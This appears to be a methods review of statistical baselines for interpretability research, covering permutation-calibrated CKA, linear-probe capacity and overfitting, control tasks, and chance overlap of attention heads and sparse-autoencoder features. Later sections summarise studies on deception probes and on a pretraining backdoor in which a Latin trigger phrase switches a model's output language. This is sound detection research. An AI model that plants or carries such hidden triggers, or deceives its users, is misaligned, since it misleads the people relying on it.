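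Another remedy is to convert each pair's score into a p-value, take the smallest, and repeat this in every shuffle. *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* describes this as Westfall and Young's "minP" method. It needs far more than 200 shuffles, because with 200 the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, and if the 288 pairs were independent, at least one would reach it by chance about three quarters of the time. Researchers can also choose the layers before seeing any scores, which removes the need for a correction.

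### Tests on synthetic representations

Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data, where they knew whether a relationship existed. They generated representations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, drawn from a normal distribution and two distributions with more extreme values. The scores included CKA, three versions of CCA, RSA, neighbor overlap and Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely one representation can be rotated onto the other. Each test used 200 shuffles and α = 0.05.

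When the representations were unrelated, calibrated scores stayed at zero in all of these settings, and the false positive rate was at most 5 percent. When the representations shared a signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. In a further test, Gröger and colleagues kept the signal fixed and added noise. Raw scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6 even after the noise made the signal undetectable, while calibrated scores fell nearly to zero. Five- and ten-dimensional signals remained detectable at higher noise levels than one-dimensional signals.

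They also used 50 random seeds to check how many shuffles are needed. The threshold settled after about 50 shuffles, and calibrated scores for unrelated data settled near zero after 100 to 200. They recommend at least 200.

Gröger and colleagues simulated the search over layers with pairs of artificial networks that had 2 to 128 layers each. Every layer contained independent noise and had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. The highest CKA score rose with the number of layers, both for raw scores and for scores calibrated separately for each layer pair. It stayed constant when they used the maxT procedure.

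The rise was probably small in absolute terms. At this ratio of width to inputs, chance CKA is about 0.89. With 1,024 inputs its standard deviation would be around 0.00015, so even a search over 128 by 128 pairs would add only about 0.001. These artificial layers also had equal chance scores, so the simulation didn't test the situation Shi and colleagues found in real networks.

Calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA in tests with 1,024 inputs. For representations of equal effective dimension, both scores can be written as the same function of raw CKA, except that calibrated CKA uses the threshold τ in place of the average chance score c. The scores match closely because τ and c are almost the same with this many inputs. For isotropic noise of width 1,024, for example, τ is only about 0.001 higher than c.

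### Inputs that come in groups

A full shuffle gives the right null baseline only if the inputs are exchangeable, and in many interpretability datasets they aren't. A dataset may contain many tokens from each of a few texts, the same sentence template filled with different names, or several photographs of the same object. Inputs from the same group tend to produce similar activations in any network, so the sample contains less information than n independent inputs would.

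An extreme example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a researcher takes 100 tokens from each of 10 texts, and the activations in both networks depend only on the text, with an effective dimension of 5. By the permutation formula, shuffling all 1,000 tokens gives an average CKA of 5/999, or about 0.005. But there are only ten different inputs, so shuffling whole texts gives 5/9, or about 0.56. Two unrelated networks would also score about 0.56 on average, which would look like overwhelming evidence of similarity when compared with the full shuffle. The error is smaller with real activations because tokens also differ within a text.

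The remedy is to restrict the shuffles. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* defined two ways to do this. Researchers can shuffle inputs only within their group, which tests whether the networks agree about the differences between members of a group. Or they can move whole groups, which tests agreement about the groups themselves but requires groups of the same size and internal structure. *Multi-level block permutation*, a later paper by Winkler and colleagues, extended the method to groups within groups, such as repeated measurements of siblings from many families.

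Shuffling within groups is valid only if the members of a group are exchangeable. Successive brain scans of one person aren't, because each scan resembles the one before it. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* explains that in such cases researchers can treat only whole participants as exchangeable. Neighboring tokens in a text pose the same problem, so it is safer to shuffle whole texts.

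Restricted shuffles can make a test much less powerful. Four texts can be arranged in only 24 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 1/24 (about 0.042), and with three texts no result can be significant at the 5 percent level. It is better to avoid the problem when collecting the data, for example by using one token per text.

### What a significant result rules out

Even with exchangeable inputs, a significant result rejects only the hypothesis that the two representations have no relationship at all. Anything that both networks encode is enough to break this hypothesis, including the length of a sentence or its topic. Suppose one direction in each network encodes sentence length and carries 10 percent of the variance. The rest is spread evenly over 20 other directions that are unrelated between the networks. With unlimited inputs, their CKA would be

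$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2+0.9^2/20}\approx 0.20 .$$

With 1,024 inputs, a permutation test would easily detect this similarity. Debiased CKA would also be about 0.20, because the similarity is real. A researcher might still describe it as a shared understanding of language when the networks share only a measure of length.

The networks don't need any training to pass the test. If two random linear maps turn the same inputs into representations of width d, the CKA with unlimited inputs is about

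$$\frac{d}{d+\gamma},$$

where γ is the effective dimension of the inputs. For inputs with an effective dimension of 50 and representations of width 1,000, this is 0.95.

Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks in an experiment of this kind and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero. They conclude that similarity from shared inputs in unrelated networks is an artifact that calibration removes. For linear maps, though, the formula gives a value near zero only if the inputs have far more effective dimensions than the representations have units. Their result therefore doesn't apply to inputs with fewer effective dimensions. For instance, the similarity that Tang and colleagues measured between untrained language models remained after debiasing.

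Researchers can control for a specific shared property by shuffling only among inputs that have the same value of it. For example, shuffling sentences only among others of the same length preserves any agreement about length, so only further agreement can raise the observed score above the threshold. Researchers can also remove the property from the activations by regression and shuffle the residuals. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* describes tests on such residuals as approximate but reliable in practice. They can also use the regression method by Cui and colleagues. All of these methods require researchers to decide in advance which properties to control for, and a property they overlook can still produce a significant result.

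### Small p-values and the size of an effect

With enough inputs, even a tiny similarity is statistically significant. A debiased CKA of 0.01 is about seven standard deviations above chance with 1,024 inputs. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of image and language models, and the similarity of every pair was significant at the 5 percent level for both CKA and neighbor overlap. Most p-values were about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. The p-values therefore couldn't show which models were more alike, and Gröger and colleagues based their conclusions on the calibrated scores.

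A high and significant score also does not mean that two networks behave alike. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) trained pairs of networks to play a game in which a sender describes an image in invented symbols and a receiver tries to pick it out. Both networks contain a module that interprets messages. Across four datasets, the CKA between the two modules ranged from 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.003 to 0.006 for shuffled inputs, and every p-value was below 0.001.

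Samiei and colleagues then used the sender's module as a stand-in for the receiver and adjusted the sender's messages to suit it. The receiver's accuracy improved at first but declined when they kept adjusting the messages for too long. They attribute the decline to differences between the stand-in and the actual receiver, and caution that the CKA scores don't establish that the two modules would make the same decisions.

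The calibrated score measures the size of a similarity better than the p-value does, but it depends on α. With many inputs, α has little effect. When Gröger and colleagues repeated their analysis with α set to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the scores changed slightly and the conclusions stayed the same. With few inputs, α matters more. For 30 inputs and effective dimensions of 10, chance CKA averages 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Calibration then reduces an observed score of 0.50 to about 0.19 at α = 0.10 and 0.14 at α = 0.01.

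Researchers can remove this dependence by using the average shuffled score in place of the threshold. Gröger and colleagues found that this version also corrected the inflation for all the measures they tested. Dividing the excess by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores worked less well, because those scores can be skewed. The resulting measure also grows with the number of inputs, so it depends on sample size, as a p-value does. If a paper reports the raw score, the average shuffled score, the threshold and α, readers can compute whichever version they need.

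The upper end of the scale can also be misleading, because a CKA of 1 may be impossible for a given pair of representations. Suppose a second representation is a copy of the first with noise added in every direction, so that their effective dimensions on 1,024 inputs are 20 and 512. If the inputs lie equally far from the center, debiased CKA can reach 1, but ordinary CKA can't exceed about 0.80. The calibrated score for ordinary CKA then can't exceed about 0.78, and readers could mistake the gap between that and 1 for a difference in what the networks represent.

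## How small samples inflate probe accuracy

When activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labels in its training data. Held-out accuracy doesn't have this bias, but it can still be too high if researchers report the best result from many layers, the test data overlap with the training data, or the labels correlate with something simpler than the property of interest. Each of the common baselines detects only some of these faults.

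### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes a weighted sum of the d activations, adds a constant, and answers yes if the result is positive. Geometrically, it cuts the d-dimensional activation space in two with a flat boundary. There are $2^n$ ways to label n examples. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of them such a boundary can reproduce without error:

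$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The formula assumes that the examples are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). It can be derived by adding one example at a time. Each separable labeling of the first $n$ examples extends to the new example in at least one way, since any boundary puts that example on one side or the other. It extends in both ways exactly when some boundary that reproduces the labeling passes through the new example, because a tiny shift can then put the example on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point leaves it one fewer dimension, so $C(n,d-1)$ labelings extend in both ways. This gives $C(n+1,d)=C(n,d)+C(n,d-1)$, which leads to the sum above.

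If n is at most d + 1, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and C equals $2^n$, so a linear probe can fit every labeling. With 2,000 examples in general position and 4,096 dimensions, it can reach 100 percent training accuracy on labels assigned by coin flip. Even at 8,194 examples, twice d + 1, it can fit exactly half of all labelings. The fraction it can fit drops sharply around that point, from almost all labelings at 7,800 examples to fewer than one in 100,000 at 8,600.

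In probing, as in CCA, a direction counts fully no matter how little variance it carries. A probe on a layer with an effective dimension of 50 can still fit 2,000 random labels perfectly if the layer's weak directions are independent. This requires very large weights, so penalizing large weights makes a perfect fit harder to reach.

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured separability in real activations. They fitted linear classifiers with very weak penalties to 28 layers on each of six datasets, which covered topics such as sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech. In 152 of the 168 layer-dataset combinations, the classifier made no training errors. Their solver did not always converge, but this could only make the count too low, because a classifier with no training errors proves that the data are separable.

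The count comes from real labels, so it reflects both real signal and spare dimensions, and distinguishing the two would require a run with shuffled labels. Either way, a perfect fit is weak evidence of high held-out accuracy. On the hate-speech data, 26 of 28 layers were separable, but the tuned probes classified 74 to 79 percent of held-out examples correctly at the best layer of each of six language models.

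### Few training examples lower held-out accuracy

If the labels are random and balanced, a probe's test accuracy averages 50 percent for any width and any number of training examples. Its accuracy on $m$ test items has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt m)$, which is 7 percentage points for 50 items and 1.6 for 1,000.

When there is a real signal, a small training set makes held-out accuracy too low. Suppose the centers of two classes lie a distance 2Δ apart, with independent noise of standard deviation one in each of d directions. The best possible accuracy is Φ(Δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that uses the difference between the two class averages in n training examples has an accuracy of about

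$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1+d/(n\Delta^2)}}\right).$$

For 4,096 dimensions and a best possible accuracy of 90 percent, this gives an accuracy of 60 percent with 100 examples, 75 percent with 1,000 and 87 percent with 10,000. Probes on real activations usually do better because most of the noise lies in fewer directions.

*Before the Choice* (2026), a study of whether language models represent options before choosing one, trained probes on activations with 5,376 dimensions. On a control that checked whether the probe was sensitive enough, the score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. A null result from a probe trained on a few hundred examples is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

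In the formula, accuracy depends on the sample only through n/d. Gao and colleagues derived a similar result for penalized logistic regression and tested it by training on subsets of different sizes. Across 12 settings, the median rank correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.86. But each correlation covers only six sample sizes, and they report the best value over a range of penalties. They also varied only n within each layer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether accuracy depends on n/d or on n alone.

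### Choosing the best layer on the test set

Probing papers often train one probe per layer and report the best. Choosing that layer by its accuracy on the same test set biases the reported accuracy upward, because the highest score tends to include favorable sampling error. With 50 balanced test items and no signal, each layer's accuracy has a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. If the accuracies of 40 layers are independent, the highest is on average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 65 percent. Trying ten token positions in each layer increases the number of probes to 400, which raises the expected maximum further.

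| Balanced test items | One probe | Best of 40 | Best of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 65% | 71% |
| 200 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 53% | 55% |

The layers of a real network resemble one another, so picking the best one usually raises the chance score less than it would if they were independent. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measures this increase for probes that predict whether a language model's answer to a medical question is correct. The score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. With shuffled labels, AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers. At the best layer, it averaged 0.56 over 16 combinations of model and writing style and reached 0.622 in one of them. Probes with real labels scored between 0.71 and 0.77, well above all of these,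 but the relevant chance value for a probe at its best layer is nearer 0.56 than 0.50.

Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the layer on separate validation data, as Gao and colleagues did, or correct for it by repeating the choice in every shuffle, as the maxT procedure does.

Selection also affects comparisons between probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) evaluates 2,000 deception probes. Using the single best probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind after seeing the results raised it by 0.108. The paper presents the larger figure as a ceiling, and part of it may be due to chance. With 200 balanced test items, the best of 2,000 independent probes with no real signal would have an expected AUROC of about 0.64. The actual probes weren't independent, which reduces the effect. Some of the gain is probably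 real, since probes matched to a kind of deception known in advance often beat the baseline on synthetic data.

### Leaks, imbalance and surface cues

Suppose a fifth of the test items have a near-copy with the same label in the training data. A probe that memorizes its training data gets these items right and guesses on the rest, so it scores 60 percent even if a coin flip decided the label of each set of copies. An ordinary label shuffle doesn't reveal the leak, because it labels each copy independently and accuracy drops to 50 percent. Researchers need to keep all copies on one side of the split, or at least shuffle labels by group so that copies share a label.

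Overlap between the splits can also lower accuracy. Gao and colleagues repeated their analysis of CounterFact, a dataset of true and false statements, with all statements about the same subject in the same split. Across six models, their probe's average best-layer accuracy rose from 84.3 to 85.8 percent. A competing method's accuracy rose more, which cut their probe's lead from 1.94 points to 0.01. Accuracy may have risen because true and false statements share subjects, so a probe that learns to associate a subject with one label in training may predict the wrong label for it in the test.

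Class imbalance is easier to handle. If 90 percent of a model's answers are honest, a deception probe that always predicts honesty is 90 percent accurate. The same probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, is 50 percent.

Surface cues are harder to rule out, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link to the wording. A more useful baseline is a classifier trained only on the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes that separate safe from unsafe prompts with the best of four text classifiers, trained on 450 prompts with the same splits as the probes. One classifier used single words, one used words and word pairs, one used short character sequences, and one used only the prompt's length. Only probe accuracy above this baseline suggests that the activations make something available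 beyond the words in the prompt.

### Shuffling the labels and refitting everything

To get a permutation null for a probe, researchers shuffle the labels, repeat the whole procedure and record the new held-out accuracy. Ojala and Garriga set out such tests for classifiers in 2010, and Combrisson and Jerbi warned neuroscientists in 2015 that classifiers often exceed the theoretical chance level on small random datasets. Each repetition must include every step that could adapt to the data, such as dimension reduction and the choice of penalty and layer. For example, *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) refits the principal components, scaling and probe within each cross-validation fold in one analysis of brain recordings.

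*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies the method to only 100 prompts, each involving conflicting values. The probe predicted whether Llama-3.3-70B would ask a clarifying question instead of answering, as it did for 42 of the prompts. Because the activations had 8,192 dimensions, the probe could have fitted any labels perfectly, by Cover's theorem. The authors therefore used five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty within each training portion. They then repeated the entire procedure on 200 label shuffles per layer.

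Balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at the first layer to between 0.83 and 0.87 in the second half of the network, peaking at 0.866. From layer 16 onward, accuracy was higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles. Each layer was tested separately, which doesn't correct for choosing the best of the 20 layers. But that choice can't explain the peak, because with no signal and 100 prompts, the best of 20 independent layers would average only about 0.6.

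A second baseline accounted for much more. The authors trained the same kind of probe on a one-billion-parameter model that had not produced any of the answers, and it reached 0.72. Ambiguous prompts tend to elicit clarifying questions, and even a small model represents that ambiguity. A probe on another model's representations of the prompts could therefore achieve about 60 percent of the large model's margin over chance, which shuffling the labels could not have revealed.

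Researchers sometimes compare a probe's direction with random directions. This doesn't test whether the probe has overfitted, because nobody fitted the random directions to the labels. With 2,000 training examples and 4,096 dimensions, a direction fitted to coin-flip labels can classify every training example correctly, while a random direction is right about half the time, so the fitted direction scores higher even when there is no signal. That advantage disappears on held-out data, but the comparison still doesn't account for the choice of layer or any leaks.

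Random directions are better suited to testing whether an intervention has a specific effect. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a fitted direction from the activations reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 prompts and from 23 to 5 on the other. Removing a random direction left the numbers at 19 and 23.

The experiment also showed that a small sample can determine a direction poorly. Directions based on the difference between class averages in each half of the prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Directions from a penalized regression separated held-out prompts about equally well, but their similarity between the two halves was only 0.29. As with CCA, good prediction doesn't mean that the individual weights are reliable.

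### The dispute over control tasks

A control task, unlike a full shuffle, measures how well a probe can exploit word identity. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag and kept it the same in the training and test data, deliberately leaking information between the two. As described earlier, a probe with one hidden layer had much lower selectivity than a linear one. When Hewitt and Liang reduced its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still scored 97.2 percent on the real task, but its accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8 to 80.6 percent. On a harder task, predicting which word in a sentence another word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0 percent) than on the real one (92.3 percent).

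Selectivity also depends on the size of the training set. For part-of-speech tags, it rose when Hewitt and Liang used fewer training sentences, because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than memorizing thousands of arbitrary tags. Control accuracy can't be much higher than the share of test words that also occur in the training data, and that share grows with the training set. Selectivity values from datasets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

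Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to control tasks on principle. They define the goal of probing as measuring the mutual information I(T;R), which is how much the activations R reduce the uncertainty about a label T. Any probe q gives a lower bound,

$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R),$$

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label and $H_q$ is the probe's expected loss on new data. A more accurate probe brings the bound closer to the true value, so choosing a weaker probe for its selectivity makes the estimate worse. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

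They also object that a control task always gives a word the same tag, even though a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution is therefore a lookup table, and selectivity penalizes probes for memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues alter the activations instead of the labels. Their control function replaces each activation vector with one that depends only on the word, and they report how much information the original adds. For part-of-speech tags in 11 languages, BERT's activations added information over fixed word vectors in only five, and the gain never exceeded 9 percent of the total uncertainty.

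With perfect probes, this gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word. Yet six of the 11 estimates were negative, and the lowest was −4.2 percent, for Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. Their criterion is therefore still affected by sample size. They also acknowledge that researchers may care about how easily a probe can extract a property as well as whether it is present.

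Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They write a probe's expected loss as

$$H(T)-I(T;R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. The loss can be low because the activations contain a lot of information or because the probe has learned to use what little they contain. Zhu and Rudzicz then argue that control tasks and control functions lead to nearly the same errors, so both should favor the same probes.

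The empirical evidence that the two criteria agree is weak, although Belinkov's review describes them as "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically". Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, so one ranking barely predicts the other. Zhu and Rudzicz call this strong agreement because it is similar to the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of each criterion. The theoretical argument also requires the random labels to be independent of the activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task they aren't, since the word determines the label and the activations identify the word.

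A probe that works by prompting a language model, introduced in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper had favored the prompting probe. *Probing via Prompting* concluded that accuracy on random tags need not come from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers fits this explanation. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), probably because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity is therefore useful for comparing probes on the same activations and data, but harder to interpret across layers or models.

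### How many examples a probe needs

In 2021 Belinkov noted that few researchers had studied how the size of a probing dataset affects the results. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to calculate the size needed. They used a standard bound on how far a trained classifier's accuracy can fall below that of the best classifier of its kind:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

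where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of possible classifiers and δ the accepted probability of error. For 4,096 dimensions and δ = 10⁻⁸, they found that about 40,000 training examples keep the shortfall below 5 points.

This figure comes from a counting error. Zhu and colleagues store each of the d + 1 weights as a 32-bit number and set $|\mathcal F|$ to $2^{32}\times(d+1)$, but the weights can take their values in any combination, so there are $2^{32(d+1)}$ possible classifiers. With the correct count, the same bound requires about 73 million examples. The bound covers the worst case, and probes need far fewer examples in practice, so neither figure is a useful guide.

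Zhu and colleagues' experiments don't depend on the bound and are more informative. They compared probes for verb tense on BERT and on GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. The accuracies differed by about 3 points in most samples. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect the difference with 80 percent probability, but 4,096 sentences were enough. A textbook calculation gives a similar answer. If exactly one of the two probes is right on a share q of the items and their accuracies differ by δ, the test needs about $7.85\,q/\delta^2$ items, which is about 1,500 for q = 0.2 and a difference of 3.2 points.

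No similar formula gives the right size for a training set, because that size depends on how the signal and noise are distributed over the layer's directions. Researchers can instead train probes on increasing fractions of the data, as in *Before the Choice*. If accuracy is still rising at the full sample size, the measured accuracy is a lower limit on what a linear probe could achieve with more data.

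### Applying this to alignment claims

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) trained probes on the last layer of language models from several families to tell whether a prompt described a positive or negative emotion. They tested the probes on emotions held out from training. Accuracy was clearly higher for models with more than 2,000 hidden dimensions than for narrower ones. Teo and colleagues conclude that abstract concepts need a sufficiently large activation space to be represented linearly, and that this linear structure makes larger models easier to manipulate by adding or removing a direction.

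Teo and colleagues don't report shuffled labels, a control task or the number of training examples for their probe experiment. Cover's theorem, which implies that a wider layer can fit more labelings, doesn't explain their finding because it applies to training accuracy. They measured accuracy on held-out emotions, where spare dimensions don't help. Their own theoretical analysis supports this. It bounds a linear classifier's capacity to fit random labels by a multiple of $\sqrt{d/n}$, so at a fixed sample size a wider layer gives more room for overfitting.

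The increase in accuracy is therefore probably real, but width may not be its cause. The wider models also have more parameters and differ in their training data, so they may represent emotion better. To isolate width, researchers could project a wide model's activations onto 1,000 random dimensions and retrain the probe. If accuracy hardly changed, the probe would not need the extra dimensions to read the concept, although the model might still have needed them to learn it. Researchers could also compare the results with those from untrained networks of each width.

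The text itself is an important baseline for deception probes. *Caught in the Act* (2025) reports on probes that detect deceptive arguments in six language models, and compares them with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which judge the same arguments from the text. If these judges did as well as the probes, the probes' accuracy would not be evidence that the activations reveal anything the text doesn't. The paper's two reliability checks don't give the accuracy expected by chance. One repeatedly removes the probe's direction and trains a new probe, to count how many directions carry the signal. The other traces which information contributes to the classification.

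The results of probes for benchmark contamination can depend heavily on the baseline. A benchmark is contaminated if a model saw its questions during training, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Liu and colleagues proposed detecting contamination with a probe on the model's activations, and reported an AUROC of 69.8 percent for Pythia-2.8B on a set of Wikipedia texts. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that the texts in the training data were older than those outside it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing topics and style. On models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where the seen and unseen items came from the same dataset, Liu and colleagues' probe reached only 54.0 and 51.9 percent.

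Braun's method compares how well a probe separates benchmark items from reference items at different depths of the network. It then subtracts the pattern found for two placebo sets, which have a similar degree of surface difference but do not differ in contamination. In simulations, refitting the probe in every label shuffle produced 2 percent false positives, while resampling the test items with the probe held fixed produced up to 9 percent.

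On real language models, only one result was nominally significant, with a p-value of 0.0075. But the placebo pattern is also an estimate. When Braun recomputed it with different random splits in four audits of deliberately contaminated models, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the permutation null. Including this uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745, and no audit showed contamination, even in the deliberately contaminated models. It remains unclear whether the activations contain no linear trace of the repeated items or the test is too weak to find it.

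## How much overlap between neurons, circuits and features is expected by chance

Interpretability researchers often compare lists, such as the attention heads behind two behaviors, the circuits that two methods find, or the features that two sparse autoencoders learn. For random lists of known length, a simple counting formula gives the overlap expected by chance. But some components appear in almost every list, so two lists overlap far more than the formula predicts even if the behaviors behind them are unrelated.

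### Counting shared items

Draw two sets of k items at random from the same pool of N. Each item in the first set has a probability of k/N of also being in the second, so the sets share k²/N items on average. The number of shared items X follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X=x)=\frac{\binom{k}{x}\binom{N-k}{k-x}}{\binom{N}{k}} .$$

Two sets that share x items cover 2k − x items between them, which gives a Jaccard index of x/(2k − x). Putting in the average value of x gives

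$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{k^2/N}{2k-k^2/N} = \frac{k}{2N-k} .$$

The exact average is slightly higher, because the Jaccard index rises at an increasing rate as x grows. For sets of different sizes a and b, the expected number of shared items is ab/N. Dividing the expected number of shared items by k gives the neighbor overlap expected by chance.

Suppose two lists of ten items have five in common, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33. Whether this overlap is more than expected by chance depends on the size of the pool the items were drawn from.

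| Items in the pool | Shared items expected | Chance Jaccard index | Probability of sharing five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | less than 1 in 100 million |

### Heads that respond to a hidden trigger

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used this calculation to study backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. The models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, had learned during pretraining to switch from English to French or German after a particular three-word Latin phrase. To find the attention heads that carry the trigger, they ran each model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign continuation became. They used a similar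 method to find the heads that normally encode the output language, comparing foreign-language contexts with English ones.

The ten strongest trigger heads and the ten strongest language heads had a Jaccard index between 0.18 and 0.43, meaning they shared three to six heads. Lists drawn uniformly at random would have an average index below 0.01. With a pool of about 500 heads, two random lists would share three or more heads less than once in a thousand draws.

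But uniform draws assume that every head is equally likely to make a top-ten list. Lasnier and colleagues cite earlier work that found nearly uniform specialization among heads, but their own results suggest otherwise. The strongest heads lie mostly in the upper layers, and in the 8-billion-parameter model the lists for different languages overlap at 0.33 or more. If the top ten heads for every behavior were drawn at random from the same 40, two unrelated behaviors would share three or more heads about half the time, and six or more less than 1% of the time.

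Comparing the trigger heads with the top heads for a behavior unrelated to language would show how much of the overlap is specific to language. The shared heads' outputs are stronger evidence than the overlap that the trigger reuses the model's language machinery. For the most strongly shared head in each model, the average output under the French trigger resembled its output in ordinary French text, and likewise for German. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of six comparisons and 0.13 in the other. Between different languages, it was closer to zero. Popular heads alone wouldn't produce this pattern.

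### Nulls that preserve selection frequency

The effect of popular items is easy to calculate. Suppose item i appears in a list with probability $\pi_i$, and two lists are otherwise independent. The expected number of shared items is then

$$\sum_i \pi_i^2 = \frac{k^2}{N} + \sum_i\Big(\pi_i-\frac{k}{N}\Big)^2 .$$

The second term is zero only if all items are equally popular. For example, if five of a model's 1,000 heads make every top-ten list and the other five places are filled at random, two unrelated behaviors share about five heads, for a Jaccard index of 0.34. This is almost 70 times the uniform chance value, although neither list contains information specific to its behavior.

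How often each feature is active strongly affects the overlap expected by chance in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs from different random seeds on the small language model Pythia-70M. Each had 16,384 features, of which at most 32 were active on any token. When an active feature had a close counterpart in another SAE, the counterpart was active on the same token 84 percent of the time. If all features were equally common, the chance rate would be 32/16,384, or 0.2 percent. Shuffling the tokens of one SAE, which preserves how often each feature is active, gave a chance rate of 8 percent. The observed 84 percent is still far above chance, but assuming equally common features made the chance rate 40 times too low.

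Researchers can also build a null from mismatched pairs. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that accept sound use the same neurons for, say, an angry voice and the written sentence "The speaker feels angry." For each label, they ranked neurons by how much more active they were for that label than for the others, once for audio and once for text. They then compared the top 100 or 200 neurons from the two rankings, choosing the number on separate validation data.

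In Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the three models, the average Jaccard index was between 0.09 and 0.13 for the four kinds of label, so about a fifth of the neurons on each list were shared. Hypergeometric tests gave p-values below 10⁻²⁹ for every label in every model. These p-values show only that the lists aren't uniform draws from a very large pool of neurons.

In the stricter comparison, Lin and colleagues paired the audio neurons for one label with the text neurons for another, such as a dog's bark with a description of a cat. This preserves the layers and neurons that each kind of input favors. Matched labels still overlapped significantly more than mismatched ones in all nine combinations of model and task that had enough labels to test, but by a much smaller margin. For the speaker's gender, which has too few labels to test, matched pairs scored 1.35 to 2.77 times as high as mismatched ones,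 and the ratios for the other tasks were comparable. Mismatched pairs for gender therefore reached 36 to 74 percent of the matched score, and that part of the overlap doesn't depend on the particular label.

A null can also preserve too much. For example, comparing French trigger heads with German language heads would remove any overlap due to heads that handle output language in general. This would suit a claim about French, but not the claim by Lasnier and colleagues, which concerns those general heads. Other nulls preserve the number of items per layer, or estimate each item's popularity from tasks that should be unrelated to the comparison.

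### Rare features look new

The same problem can make two sets of features seem more different than they are. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) designed an SAE that needs less storage because each feature's direction has only a few nonzero entries out of 512. To test whether it learns different features from an ordinary SAE, he recorded the tokens on which each feature was active. He called a feature novel if its set of tokens had a Jaccard index below 0.1 with that of every feature in the ordinary SAE.

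Rare features pass this test easily. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1 percent of tokens have a chance Jaccard index of about 0.005. If one feature is active on 1 percent of tokens and another on more than 10 percent, their index stays below 0.1 even if the first is active only where the second is. Mendoza-Smith therefore drew 20 random sets of tokens for each feature, each the same size as the set on which the feature is active, and calculated how often these random sets would count as novel.

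With seven nonzero entries per feature, 85 percent of the new SAE's features were novel, compared with 97 percent of the random sets. With 200 entries, the figures were 60 and 100 percent. The new features therefore overlap with ordinary ones more than equally rare random features would, but 85 percent is close to the 97 percent expected if there were no relationship.

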